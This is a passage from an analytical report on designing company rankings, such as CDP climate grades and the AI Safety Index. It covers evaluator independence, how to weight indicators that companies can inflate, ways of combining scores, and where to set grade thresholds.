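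The regulation has applied since 2 July 2026, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises it. CDP's *Regulatory Compliance and Governance* states that CDP has applied for authorisation through a company in Berlin, which will also ask ESMA to endorse the scores that CDP's British company produces. To comply, CDP is moving its consulting business into a separate legal entity.

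Even when consultants and scorers work in different companies, those companies can have the same owners. An owner of both profits when a consulting client is pleased with its grade and renews its contract. CDP's new investor, Permira, is a commercial firm, and the charitable CDP Foundation was due to remain a shareholder with board representation. Li, Lou and Zhang found higher ratings after a change of owner, so legally separating two sister companies may not be enough to keep scoring independent.

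CDP could reassure readers by publishing a list of the companies that buy its consulting or data services. Anyone could then check whether clients get better grades than similar companies that buy nothing. If clients did get better grades, good advice might account for part of the difference, but CDP would at least have to explain it in public.

### The people who grade AI companies

The Future of Life Institute chose the seven reviewers of its AI Safety Index based on their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". They include professors of computer science and specialists in governance. The institute assigns reviewers to domains according to their expertise, so not every reviewer grades every domain.

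A reviewer with no financial tie to the companies may still take sides on AI policy. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute is also an advocacy organisation, and it chooses the indicators and the reviewers and gathers the evidence. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement that the institute organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company can therefore earn credit for supporting the institute's campaign, and outsiders can't tell how much because reviewers choose their own weights.

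None of this shows that the grades are wrong. The institute's views are public, and most people who know enough to grade AI safety have opinions about it. But the institute would do better to record the endorsement beside the grade and leave it out of the calculation. It could also ask an outside body, such as a national academy of sciences, to choose some of the reviewers.

Keeping individual grades confidential protects reviewers from pressure, since some may need research access or funding from companies they have marked down. It also hides how much a single reviewer can change the result. Suppose four reviewers graded OpenAI in one domain, and one had given it a B- instead of a C. Its domain average would have risen by 0.175 and its overall average by about 0.03, enough to raise its overall grade from a C to a C+. Publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain would help readers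 spot close calls without revealing who gave which grade.

Stanford's index faced a conflict of interest when Kevin Klyman, one of its authors, took a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the 13 companies it scored. The index team disclosed this on the first page of its 2025 paper. The team says that it had finalised all the scores before he started, that he took no further part, and that Rishi Bommasani, another author, independently reviewed his contributions.

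People usually discuss a job for weeks or months before they start it, so a grader should stop scoring a company as soon as those talks begin, and someone outside the team should review the grader's earlier work on that company. The EU has had a similar rule for credit rating agencies since 2009. When an analyst joins a company they helped to rate, the agency has to review their relevant work from the previous two years. Readers of the Stanford index can compare each score with a written indicator and the company's disclosure, which they couldn't do with a letter grade from a panel member.

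### Who hires the evaluators

AI companies also use outside evaluators to test their models before release, and the AI Safety Index gives the companies credit for it. For the 2026 edition, the institute added questions about each evaluator's financial ties to the company (such as fees or investments), governance ties (such as a shared director), and commercial dependency (such as getting most of its income from one developer). The companies describe these ties themselves, so the institute should ask the evaluators the same questions and compare the answers.

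One company told the institute that its payments do not depend on the evaluators' conclusions. That rules out paying for favorable conclusions, but an evaluator who wants to test the company's next model still has a reason to judge the current one favorably. The problem remains even when evaluators are unpaid. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needs them to give it access.

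Companies also control much of what evaluators can publish. OpenAI told the institute that a confidentiality agreement covers the results of pre-release testing and that evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish them. It also has the final say over what appears in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. METR published its own report after OpenAI reviewed it, and noted that the review had not changed its conclusions. Google DeepMind publishes high-level summaries of outside tests and has the final say over their content. Readers of these summaries can't tell whether the evaluator would have written the same thing.

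Companies have a legitimate reason to review reports, since a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could be dangerous. But the evaluator could mark each place where the company removed text and state whether that text would change the conclusion.

### Audits by law and by promise

In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they check a company continuously, using methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for developers of the most advanced models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

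The levels would show a ranker how much confidence an audit deserves, as the distinction between limited and reasonable assurance does. But a ranker should separately record who appointed and paid the auditor, because a thorough auditor can still be afraid of losing a client.

Illinois's law on advanced AI, SB 315, will require outside audits from 2028. This will stop developers from avoiding audits altogether, but not from looking for a lenient auditor. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement will be much like Gujarat's before 2009. The pressure on auditors could be even greater, since only a few companies build the most advanced models and losing one as a client could cost an auditor a large part of its income.

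California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register gives the public information about the auditors but doesn't publish their findings. It helps a developer avoid frauds and amateurs, but it doesn't assign auditors or change who pays them. In Gujarat, all the auditors had certificates, and that did not make them independent.

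In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see how staff use unreleased models and check whether the logs match the company's claims. But they could become less independent, because they would spend their days with the people they evaluate and some might hope to work for the company.

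American bank supervision offers a model. Regulators choose the examiners they place inside the largest banks. National banks pay fees to the regulator, which then pays the examiners, so no bank pays its own examiner directly. A senior examiner generally can't take a job at the bank for a year after leaving the regulator. The examiners' ratings are confidential, however, so a ranker couldn't use them. An AI company could copy the rules on choosing, paying and later hiring examiners, but let its evaluators publish a short opinion.

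A scorecard could judge all these arrangements with three questions, each worth up to two points.

| Question | No points | One point | Two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluator? | The company, separately for each model | The company, for a fixed term of several years | An outside body, at random from a list |
| Who pays? | The company, at a price it negotiates | The company, at a fixed price | A common fund |
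| Who controls what the public sees? | The company | The evaluator, after the company has removed secrets and the evaluator has marked the gaps | The evaluator, with an outsider to settle disputes about secrets |

On the first two questions, Gujarat's old system would score zero out of four, the experiment would score four, and the 2015 version would score three. Google DeepMind's summaries would score zero on the third question. The Anthropic and OpenAI pledges should score zero until the companies publish the terms, since "embedded evaluator" could describe anything from a bank-style examiner to a contractor the company can dismiss at any time.

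## Weighting and combining indicators

An auditor can recalculate a company's emissions from its fuel bills but has no similar way to check a written description of its climate strategy. Most rankings use both kinds of answer, so the ranker has to decide how much weight to give each. It also has to decide whether a good result on one topic can make up for a bad result on another.

CDP says its category weights reflect how much each category matters to a company's progress towards environmental stewardship. Weighting by importance is a sensible starting point, but Callery found that companies changed what they disclosed when CDP changed the value of a question. The ranker should therefore expect an answer to become less reliable as its weight rises.

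### The best weight for an answer companies can inflate

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that anyone who scores manipulable data should give it less weight than it seems to deserve, even after allowing for the manipulation. Their examples include search engines ranking websites and colleges using test scores, but the argument also applies to company rankings.

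In a simple version, each company has a true quality q and a gaming ability g, which is how readily it inflates its report when doing so would raise its score. Both are measured relative to the average company, so each has a mean of 0. Each also has a variance of 1, and the two are independent, so good companies are no better or worse at gaming than bad ones. If the ranker gives the report a weight w, the company reports q + w·g, so it inflates more when the report counts for more. The ranker publishes a score of w times the report.

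The score misses the company's true quality by w²·g − (1 − w)·q. Squaring the misses and averaging them over all companies gives the mean squared error:

(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first part is the loss from using the report too little, and the second is the loss from gaming that affects the score. The table shows four weights a ranker might choose.

| Weight | How the ranker chose it | Too little use | Gaming | Total error |
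|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It ignores the reports and scores every company as average | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | It studied honest reports, made before they counted | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | It found the weight that is right for the reports it produces | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | It fixed the best weight in advance | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

A ranker that tests its questionnaire before anyone cares about the result will get honest reports and choose a weight of 1. Once companies respond to that weight, the score is no more accurate than giving every company the same grade.

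The ranker can correct this by studying the inflated reports. When companies respond to a weight w, the weight that best fits their reports is 1/(1 + w²). After a year with a weight of 1, the ranker would cut it to 0.5. Companies would then inflate less, so the weight that best fits the next reports would be 0.8, and the one after that 0.61. If the ranker kept adjusting, the weight would settle at about 0.68, the solution of w³ + w = 1.

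At a weight of 0.68, the ranker makes the best use of the reports it receives, but lowering the weight further would improve the reports. A small cut makes every company inflate less, and it barely reduces accuracy for a given set of reports because error changes little near the best weight. Total error is lowest when 2w³ + w = 1, which gives a weight w of about 0.59.

Keeping the weight at 0.59 is difficult. Companies then inflate their reports so little that a weight of 0.74 would be justified, but raising it will bring the gaming back. A ranker could avoid the temptation by announcing its weights several years ahead. This is easier for a ranker as dominant as CDP than for an ESG agency with many competitors. A small agency has little influence on what companies report, so underusing the data just makes its rating less accurate than its rivals' ratings.

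Allowing for gaming at all cuts the error from 1.00 to 0.32, and further refinement lowers it only to 0.29. Frankel and Kartik find that when quality and gaming ability are independent, the best weight fixed in advance is at least about 79% of the weight reached by trial and error, however easy gaming is.

### What the result depends on

Gaming causes errors in a ranking because some companies are better at it than others. If every company inflated its answer by ten points, the order wouldn't change, and the ranker could correct the scores by subtracting ten from each. Suppose random audits find that every company overstated its answer to one question by about ten points, while on another question half overstated by 20 points and half didn't overstate at all. The average overstatement is the same, but only the second question needs a lower weight. Rankers that audit should therefore record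 how much the overstatement varies as well as its average.

The 0.59 also depends on good and bad companies being equally skilled at gaming. Online sellers who buy fake reviews, one of Frankel and Kartik's examples, may also be the ones who cut corners on their products. When the worst companies inflate the most, the reports look more alike, and if the gaming is mild, the ranker may have to exaggerate the remaining differences with a weight above 1. At CDP the opposite could be true, since a large company with a sustainability department may both perform better and write better answers. A polished answer would then be some evidence of quality, and the score would be more accurate.

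The model also treats all inflation as worthless and assumes the ranker only wants an accurate score. A ranker may want a higher weight if companies respond to it partly by improving. In the Stanford index, for example, a developer that publishes more because an indicator counts toward its score is doing what the index is meant to encourage. The discount makes more sense for a question about climate strategy, where a company can raise its score just by writing a better answer.

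Finally, the model assumes that the score rises in a straight line with the report and that every extra point is worth the same to a company. Letter grades break that assumption near a threshold, where one point can change the grade. Frankel and Kartik call their model deliberately stylised, so rankers should not copy its 0.59. The direction of the advice has some support from a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues, cited in *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019), in which a scoring rule that anticipated manipulation outperformed one that ignored it.

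### Two indicators and a reader

Ball extends the model to several indicators. Suppose a ranker has two for each pump manufacturer. The first is energy use, taken from bills that the company can't inflate. The second is the company's written account of how it manages energy, which it can inflate. If all companies were honest, each indicator would measure quality with an independent error of variance 1. The ranker would then give each a weight of 1/3, and the mean squared error would be 0.333.

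Suppose companies differ widely in how well they can inflate the written account, with a standard deviation of 2 in gaming ability. If the ranker keeps equal weights, the error rises to 0.383. The best weights fixed in advance are 3/8 for the bills and 1/4 for the written account, or 60% and 40% of the total, and they reduce the error to 0.359. Reweighting is much cheaper than auditing, but it reverses a little less than half of the increase in error. To reverse the rest, the ranker would have to make the written account impossible to inflate, for instance by auditing it.

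In Ball's model, readers can end up better informed when they see only the total score than when they see every answer. An investor who could see both answers would notice that the low weight had made the written accounts more honest, and would want to raise their weight from 0.25 to 0.29. If all investors did this, companies would have more reason to inflate what they write.

That is a reason to keep answers private, but it seems a weak one for rankings of this kind. In the example above, full publication would raise the error only from 0.359 to about 0.362. The model also leaves out the outside scrutiny that published answers receive, and losing that scrutiny could easily raise the error by more.

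### When a strength hides a weakness

Adding up weighted indicators lets a company offset a bad result with a good one. Suppose a ranking scores three invented AI developers, Fennel, Marram and Sorrel, out of 100 for testing, disclosure and security. The table shows four ways to combine the scores. The gate caps a company's overall score at 49 if it scores below 40 in any area.

| Company | Testing | Disclosure | Security | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Mean with a gate |
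|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fennel | 90 | 90 | 10 | 63 | 43 | 10 | 49 |
| Marram | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Sorrel | 62 | 58 | 39 | 53 | 52 | 39 | 49 |

Fennel ranks first by arithmetic mean, even though its security is probably too weak to prevent the theft of its models. It ranks last by geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three scores. Using the geometric mean also changes what Fennel should work on next. Ten more points in either security or testing would raise its arithmetic mean by 3.3. The same ten points would raise its geometric mean by about 11 in security but by only 1.5 in testing.

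All three means belong to one family. Raise each of n scores to a power p, average the results and take the p-th root:

((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The power mean with exponent p is the arithmetic mean when p = 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls without limit. A designer who finds the geometric mean too lenient but the minimum too harsh can choose a negative p between these limits. With p = −1, for example, Fennel would get 25.

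A practical weakness of the geometric mean is that a single zero makes the whole score zero. It therefore needs a scale on which zero means the absence of what is being measured. On the US college scale, an F is worth 0 only by convention. If every grade were worth one point more, companies with an F would have nonzero scores, and their order would depend on the convention chosen.

Grading each company by its lowest area score is the strictest rule and the most sensitive to errors. A company can raise its grade only by improving its weakest area, and one misjudged score can decide that grade. The more areas a ranking covers, the more likely it is that some company will come last through bad luck in one of them.

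A gate lets companies keep most of the credit for their strengths, but it makes the overall score jump at the threshold. Sorrel is one point short on security and gets the same 49 as Fennel, which is 30 points short. Sorrel therefore has a strong reason to gain one more security point by any means, while Fennel has almost no reason to.

These rules also affect which answers a company gains most from inflating. Under an arithmetic mean, a company can inflate whichever answer is easiest and use the points to offset a weakness it can't hide. Under a minimum or a gate, those points help only if they are in the area that holds the company back. But when a single answer decides whether a company moves up, that answer has enormous weight for a company close to passing. By Frankel and Kartik's argument, an answer that companies can easily inflate is least suited to that role, so gates should be reserved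 for facts that someone outside the company can check.

### CDP's gates

CDP combines the two approaches, using weighted averages at the Management and Leadership levels and gates between levels. Until 2023 it applied its essential criteria only to the A List. For its 2024 climate scores, it extended them to the lower levels to set a consistent baseline of reporting. A company that misses one of a level's essential criteria stays at the level below.

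The criteria for a company outside the specialised sectors cover about a dozen topics. The table shows some of CDP's 2024 requirements for four of them.

| Topic | Awareness | Management | Leadership | A List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Has a process for managing environmental risks | Reports at least one climate risk, or explains why there is none | Reports how a risk or opportunity affected its strategy or financial planning | None |
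| Board | Gives a board-level position responsibility for climate | Reports how often climate is on the board's agenda | Has climate expertise on the board | None |
| Executive pay | None | None | Pays at least one top executive an incentive for managing environmental issues | Discloses the performance measures used |
| Transition plan | None | None | Has a plan in line with 1.5°C, or intends to develop one within two years | Has made the plan public |

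An outsider can check few of these from the response. A company can put climate on the board's agenda even if the board barely discusses it. The pay criterion is better because listed companies in many countries have to report how they pay their top executives, so a scorer could compare those reports with the response. CDP's gate on outside verification of emissions is stronger still.

The transition plan criterion at the Leadership level is the weakest of the four, because a company can meet it by saying it intends to write a plan. The pump manufacturer could have promised in 2024 to write one within two years, met the criterion, and made the same promise again in 2026. CDP could prevent this by accepting the promise only once and checking the company's earlier response for it.

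Gates also increase the effect of scoring mistakes. Suppose a company must meet 20 separate requirements to get an A, and scorers wrongly fail companies on each one 1% of the time. A company that meets all 20 would still have an 18% chance of missing its A. In a weighted average, the same mistakes would lower its score by a point or two. The more gates a ranking has, the more it needs a quick appeals process.

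### From points to minimum requirements at B Lab

B Lab, the nonprofit that certifies companies as B Corps, went further and replaced its points total. For years a company qualified by earning 80 of the roughly 200 points in B Lab's assessment, from any mix of areas, so excellent staff benefits could make up for doing little about emissions. A company could also aim for the 80 points that were easiest to earn. Two certified companies might have had few good practices in common.

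Under B Lab's 2025 standards, a company has to meet minimum requirements in each of seven topics, including climate action, human rights, fair work and government affairs, which covers lobbying. The requirements vary with the company's size and industry. A customer who sees the B Corp label can now assume the company met the requirements in every topic, which the old total score didn't guarantee.

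The change suits a certificate, which a company either has or doesn't, but it would work less well for a graded ranking. If every company that met the seven minimums got the same grade, none would have a reason to do more, and a buyer couldn't tell the best from the barely adequate. A graded ranking therefore still needs to award points for practices that go beyond the minimums. Minimum requirements also don't make a company's evidence more reliable, so a company can meet a policy requirement on paper as easily as it could earn a point for having the policy.

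### Recalculating the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index calculates a company's overall score as the arithmetic mean of six equally weighted domain scores. The Future of Life Institute publishes a letter grade for each domain, so anyone can try other ways of combining them. The last three columns of the table use the numerical values of those letters. The averages are lower than the published scores because the institute appears to round domain grades down, as it does overall grades.

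| Company | Published score | Average of six letters | Without Information Sharing | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.98 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.80 | 1.0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0 |
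| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0 |

Information Sharing is the obvious domain to leave out as a test, because half of its ten indicators record whether a company has joined something, such as the EU's code of practice or the institute's own survey. A company can do that without making its models safer. Leaving out the domain lowers every company's average by at most 0.15 and doesn't change their order.

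Under the minimum rule, six of the nine companies would score zero, as they would under the geometric mean. Meta would get the same result as Mistral, and Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition would disappear. All six got an F in Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Leaving that domain out would lift only Meta above zero, because the other five also got an F in another domain. An F can stand for a domain average as high as 0.69, so some of these zeros are lower than the scores the reviewers gave.

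The effect of a gate would depend heavily on where the institute set it. If a company needed at least a D in every domain for an overall C, the top three would all pass, but if it needed a C- in every domain, all three would drop to an overall C-. With so few companies, the institute could see in advance which ones a proposed gate would affect, so it should justify the level before it collects the evidence.

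Some places in the ranking don't depend on the weights. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in all six domains, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's, so no weighting of the letter grades can reverse that order. At the other end of the ranking, Mistral told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Different weights wouldn't help Mistral much, because it has an F in five domains and a D- in the sixth and so can't average more than a D-. Its complaint could change the result only if the institute changed the indicators or how reviewers interpret them.

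The weights matter more in the middle of the ranking. Removing Current Harms, the domain that relies most on outside tests, would move xAI from seventh to fifth when the ranking is calculated from letter grades. If Current Harms were the only domain, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai would overtake Meta. Developers don't supply the test results, which is a reason to give this domain more weight, although they can train their models on public test questions. Doubling its weight wouldn't change the order calculated from letter grades.

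Grouping indicators also sets their weights. Information Sharing has ten indicators and Safety Frameworks has four, but each domain counts for a sixth of the grade. An average indicator in Safety Frameworks is therefore worth two and a half times as much as one in Information Sharing. If all 37 indicators counted equally, Information Sharing would make up 27% of the grade instead of 17%, and Anthropic's average across its letter grades would rise from 2.55 to 2.68. Intentionally or not, the institute's grouping limits how much a company can gain by signing pledges.

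### How much of the disagreement comes from weights

ESG rating agencies often disagree about the same company. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon tested whether different weights explain this. They sorted the indicators of six agencies into a common set of categories and split the disagreement into three parts.

| Source of disagreement | Share | What it would mean for the pump manufacturer |
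|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | Both agencies grade labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases |
| Scope | 38% | One agency grades lobbying and the other doesn't |
| Weight | 6% | Both grade emissions in the same way, but one counts them for more |

A designer with limited time should therefore spend most of it choosing and checking indicators. Weights may still do harm despite their small share. The study compares agencies' views of the same companies and doesn't measure how companies change their reports when a weight changes, which Callery studied.

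Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that an agency's overall view of a company seemed to influence its grades in individual categories. The same could happen on the AI Safety Index panel, where one reviewer may grade a company in several domains. A reviewer who admires a company's research might grade its whistleblowing policy more generously. Assigning different reviewers to each domain would reduce this effect, but a panel of seven would then have only one or two reviewers per domain.

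### Whether to publish the weights

Companies can aim at weights only if they know them, so a ranker might consider keeping them secret. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer make the theoretical case for secrecy in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows better than his employer which is easier. If he knows how much each task counts, he concentrates on the easier one. If he doesn't know which counts more, he may do some of both to be safe. Ball cites their paper for examples of gaming in existing rankings, including hospitals that admit healthier patients to improve their scorecards and law schools that hire their own graduates to rise in the US News rankings.

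Suppose the pump manufacturer has 100 hours to spend on its emissions and water scores. Each hour earns 1 point for emissions or 0.8 points for water. If the ranker announces equal weights, the company gets an overall score of 50 by spending every hour on emissions and 45 by dividing its time equally, so it ignores water.

Keeping the weights secret encourages a company to divide its effort between topics only if it wants to avoid a bad result more than it wants a very good one. Suppose a ranker secretly tosses a coin to decide which of two topics counts for 80% of the score and which for 20%. A company that spends all its time on emissions, one of the two topics, will earn either 80 or 20 points, while one that divides its time equally will earn either 48 or 42. A company that needs 40 points to keep its grade will divide its time, because both possible scores are high enough. But a company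 that cares only about its average score will spend all its time on emissions, which earns an average of 50 points rather than 45.

This explains why Ball reaches a different conclusion. He finds that among scores that add up weighted indicators, random weights can't do better than fixed ones. In his model, companies care only about their average result and all gaming is waste, so the uncertainty deters nobody and makes the score noisier. In Ederer, Holden and Meyer's model, by contrast, the employer wants the worker to put effort into both tasks. Secrecy is therefore more useful in a ranking meant mainly to get companies to pay attention to every topic than in one meant mainly to predict which company is better.

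Secrecy also has drawbacks that neither model includes. A company that doesn't know the weights can't tell whether the ranker made a mistake, and readers can't tell whether the ranker adjusted the weights to favour a client or an ally. A company may also reasonably feel that it is unfair to be graded by rules it can't see. Secret weights also leak to some companies and not others. If CDP hid its weights, a consultancy that both scored responses and advised companies might know more about them than its competitors did, and its clients would benefit.

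A ranker could get much of the benefit with fewer drawbacks by publishing a range for each weight, drawing the exact weights by public lottery after the deadline, and then publishing them. Companies couldn't target the weights in advance, but anyone could recalculate the scores afterwards. If the weights were 60% and 40% and the lottery decided only which topic got which, a company with 70 points on one topic and 50 on the other would score 62 or 58. A company with 60 on both would score 60 either way, so the draw would affect only companies with uneven scores. The ranker should also publish a version with constant weights, because the draw could otherwise change a company's score from year to year.

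The weighting in the AI Safety Index is partly secret. The Future of Life Institute publishes the domain weights but sets none within a domain, where each reviewer decides what matters most. The institute acknowledges a tension between this discretion and consistency across reviewers and domains. The discretion also leaves companies unsure how much each indicator will count. Returning the survey might add nothing to a company's score if reviewers ignored that indicator. If they all gave it half the weight in its domain, moving from an F to an A on it would add 0.33 to the overall average, five times as much as under equal weights.

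That uncertainty probably discourages some targeting, but less than a lottery would. The panel has hardly changed since the previous edition, and the institute publishes recommendations to each company, so a company can learn what the reviewers care about. The reviewers' weights also never become public, as weights drawn by lottery would, so nobody can check whether the reviewers treated two companies alike. A reviewer could weigh an indicator heavily for one company and lightly for another without noticing. The institute could ask the reviewers to write down their weights before they see the evidence, and publish the average for each indicator along with the grades.

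## Setting the bands and moving them over time

Once a ranker has combined its indicators into a score, it can publish the number or convert it to a letter grade. A buyer comparing 400 suppliers will find a B easier to use than 71.4%. But the band of scores that each letter covers also affects which companies have a reason to inflate their answers, and by how much.

### What one point is worth at CDP

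CDP's 2024 scoring guide set these bands for climate change.

| Level | Score at that level | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 1–49% | D- |
| Disclosure | 50–79% | D |
| Awareness | 1–44% | C- |
| Awareness | 45–79% | C |
| Management | 1–44% | B- |
| Management | 45–79% | B |
| Leadership | 1–79% | A- |
| Leadership | 80–100% | A |

The bands for water were the same. For forests, 75% at Management was enough to reach Leadership.

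Suppose the pump manufacturer meets all the essential criteria and scores 91% at Disclosure, 84% at Awareness, 79% at Management and 62% at Leadership. It passes the lower two levels but stops at Management and gets a B, as it would with any Management score from 45% to 79%. One more percentage point at Management, to 80%, would move it up to Leadership, where its 62% would earn an A-.

That point can raise the grade even further. If the company had 81% at Leadership, going from 79% to 80% at Management would take it straight from B to A. Under rules like these, a company can also fall from A to B by slipping just below the Management threshold or missing one essential criterion. Saab's climate grade fell that far in 2026, according to Miljö & Utveckling, but the fall alone doesn't show how much Saab's practices or answers changed.

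CDP's general guidance for 2026 leaves the percentages to a separate scoring introduction for each questionnaire, so 80% may no longer apply. In 2024, CDP reviewed the percentages during scoring and could change them until it released the grades.

### What bands do to inflated answers

With bands, a company in the middle of a band gains nothing by slightly inflating its score, while a company just below a threshold can gain a whole band. Suppose a ranking has thresholds every 20 points and companies are spread evenly along the scale. Each point is worth €1,000 to a company on average, so moving up a band is worth €20,000. Inflating a score by x points costs 500x² euros in drafting time and risk, so each further point costs more than the last.

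If the ranker publishes exact scores, every company inflates its score by one point, because inflating it further would cost more than it gains. If the ranker publishes only bands, a company in the middle of a band gains nothing from one extra point and answers honestly. A company d points below a threshold gains €20,000 by inflating its score by d points, which costs €500d². Any company less than about 6.3 points below the threshold will therefore profit from inflating and do it. The table compares the results for companies in the middle of the scale, which always have a threshold above them.

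| | Exact scores | 20-point bands |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that inflate | All | 32% |
| Largest inflation | 1 point | 6.3 points |
| Average inflation across all companies | 1 point | 1 point |
| Average cost per company | €500 | About €2,100 |

The bands make most companies honest, but average score inflation stays the same and companies waste more money on inflating their scores. The errors also matter more, because almost a third of companies get a better grade than they deserve, whereas the order doesn't change when every company adds one point.

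The averages match because of the cost formula. Suppose instead that companies can add up to three points at no cost but can't add more, perhaps because auditors would notice. Every company would then add three points under exact scores, but under bands only 15% would inflate their scores, and those companies would add 1.5 points on average. Bands therefore work best when a ranker can already prevent large inflation.

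Bands also let a company well above a threshold neglect its practices for a while without losing its grade.

### Why coarse grades can attract more companies

*Coarse Grades* (Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen, 2018) makes a different argument for bands. Certifiers that have measured quality precisely often publish only a pass or a letter, and the paper argues that they do this because coarse grades encourage companies of middling quality to apply. The public can learn more from the extra applicants than it loses in detail.

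In the earlier example of pump manufacturers with records from 0 to 100, publishing cost 10 points, so companies below 20 stayed silent and customers assumed that each had a record of 10. Now suppose a ranker gives every company between 10 and 22 the same grade, "Entry", and publishes exact scores above that. Customers value an Entry company at 16, the middle of the band. After the cost of 10, the company is left with 6, which is more than the 5 that customers assume for silent companies now that only those below 10 stay silent. A manufacturer with a record of 12 will therefore take part, whereas it would have been left with only 2 if the ranker had published the manufacturer's exact score.

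Customers lose a little detail about companies between 20 and 22, but they can now tell companies below 10 from those just above. The mean squared error of their estimates falls from 6.7 to 2.3. Coarser grades can help when taking part is more expensive. At a cost of 40 points, exact scores would attract only companies above 80, while a pass mark at 50 would attract every company above 50. The error would fall from 427 to 208, and a scheme with several grades could reduce it further.

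The argument that wider bands encourage companies to take part applies only when companies can choose whether to be graded and the ranker keeps the exact scores private. CDP meets both conditions, since it gives no grade to companies that don't respond and publishes only letter grades. The Future of Life Institute grades companies even if they ignore its survey and publishes scores to two decimal places, so wider bands wouldn't give companies a new reason to take part.

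Harbaugh and Rasmusen also assume that the certifier knows each company's true quality. When companies report on themselves, some of the new participants may have reached the lowest grade by overstating their practices. A wide band attracts participants at the bottom of the ranking, so a ranker that wants more companies to take part could make the lowest band wide and the bands above it narrower.

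### Refrigerators and late flights

Companies aim at thresholds. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Sébastien Houde studied how manufacturers responded to Energy Star, a pass-or-fail US government label for efficient appliances. In 2008 the government tightened the requirement for full-size refrigerators from 15% less electricity than the federal limit to 20% less. Houde found that models bunched at the requirement and certified models sold for more than similar ones without the label.

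Manufacturers may have produced this bunching honestly, by designing refrigerators to just meet the requirement, and those refrigerators still use less electricity. But a manufacturer that could have cut electricity use by 25% had little reason to go beyond 20%, because the label would have been the same.

Airlines could reach their threshold by changing what they reported as well as what they did. The US Department of Transportation ranks airlines by the share of their flights that arrive less than 15 minutes late, so a flight 14 minutes late counts as on time, while one 16 minutes late counts the same as one three hours late. *Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices* (Silke Forbes, Mara Lederman and Trevor Tombe, 2015) predicted each flight's delay from the time it landed, then checked whether flights on course to be about 15 minutes late reached the gate unusually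 quickly. Bad weather or a crowded airport should affect flights heading for 12-minute and 16-minute delays about equally, so a sudden difference near 15 minutes suggests that staff were aiming at the threshold.

Airlines' responses varied with how they were run. The signs of aiming at the threshold came from airlines that paid staff bonuses based on the ranking. In 1995, for example, Continental began paying employees $65 for each month it finished in the top five. Some airlines also let staff record arrival times by hand, which made it easy to report a 15-minute delay as 14 minutes. Unlike a false arrival time, actually reaching the gate sooner helped the passengers on that flight, though it may have delayed others.

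For the same reason, CDP should not count executive bonuses that depend on its own grade. In 2024, one of its essential criteria for the Leadership level was an incentive for a top executive to manage environmental issues. A bonus for cutting emissions may serve that purpose, but a bonus for getting an A from CDP would give the executive a reason to inflate the company's answers.

Neither study shows how much companies inflate their answers to CDP. Bunching could be worse there because a written answer is easier to change than a refrigerator, but companies don't know exactly how a scorer will mark their text, which could limit it. CDP has the percentages needed to check for bunching at 80%, but the public can't check because it sees only the letter grades.

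### OpenAI's downgrade

A small change in score can change a company's grade in the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31 in December 2025 and 2.28 in July 2026. A C+ required 2.30, so OpenAI lost its C+ after its score fell by 0.03 on a scale that runs above 4.

In December, the institute required at least three reviewers for each domain. If one of three reviewers lowers a domain's grade by one step, such as from B to B-, the overall score falls by about 0.017. One such change would have dropped OpenAI below a C+.

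Two of the eight December reviewers also left the panel, and one new reviewer joined. The institute added two indicators to the Current Harms domain, covering safety incidents and military use. OpenAI's total barely changed, but its individual domains moved more, with letter grades falling in three, rising in two and staying the same in one.

Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't calculate the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary if the institute chose a different panel of similar experts. Suppose it is 0.1, which would be about right if four reviewers graded each domain, their grades had a standard deviation of 0.5, and their errors were independent. OpenAI's published score is 0.02 below the threshold, or 0.2 standard errors, so there is about a 42% chance that the average score from a very large panel of similar experts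 would be above the threshold.

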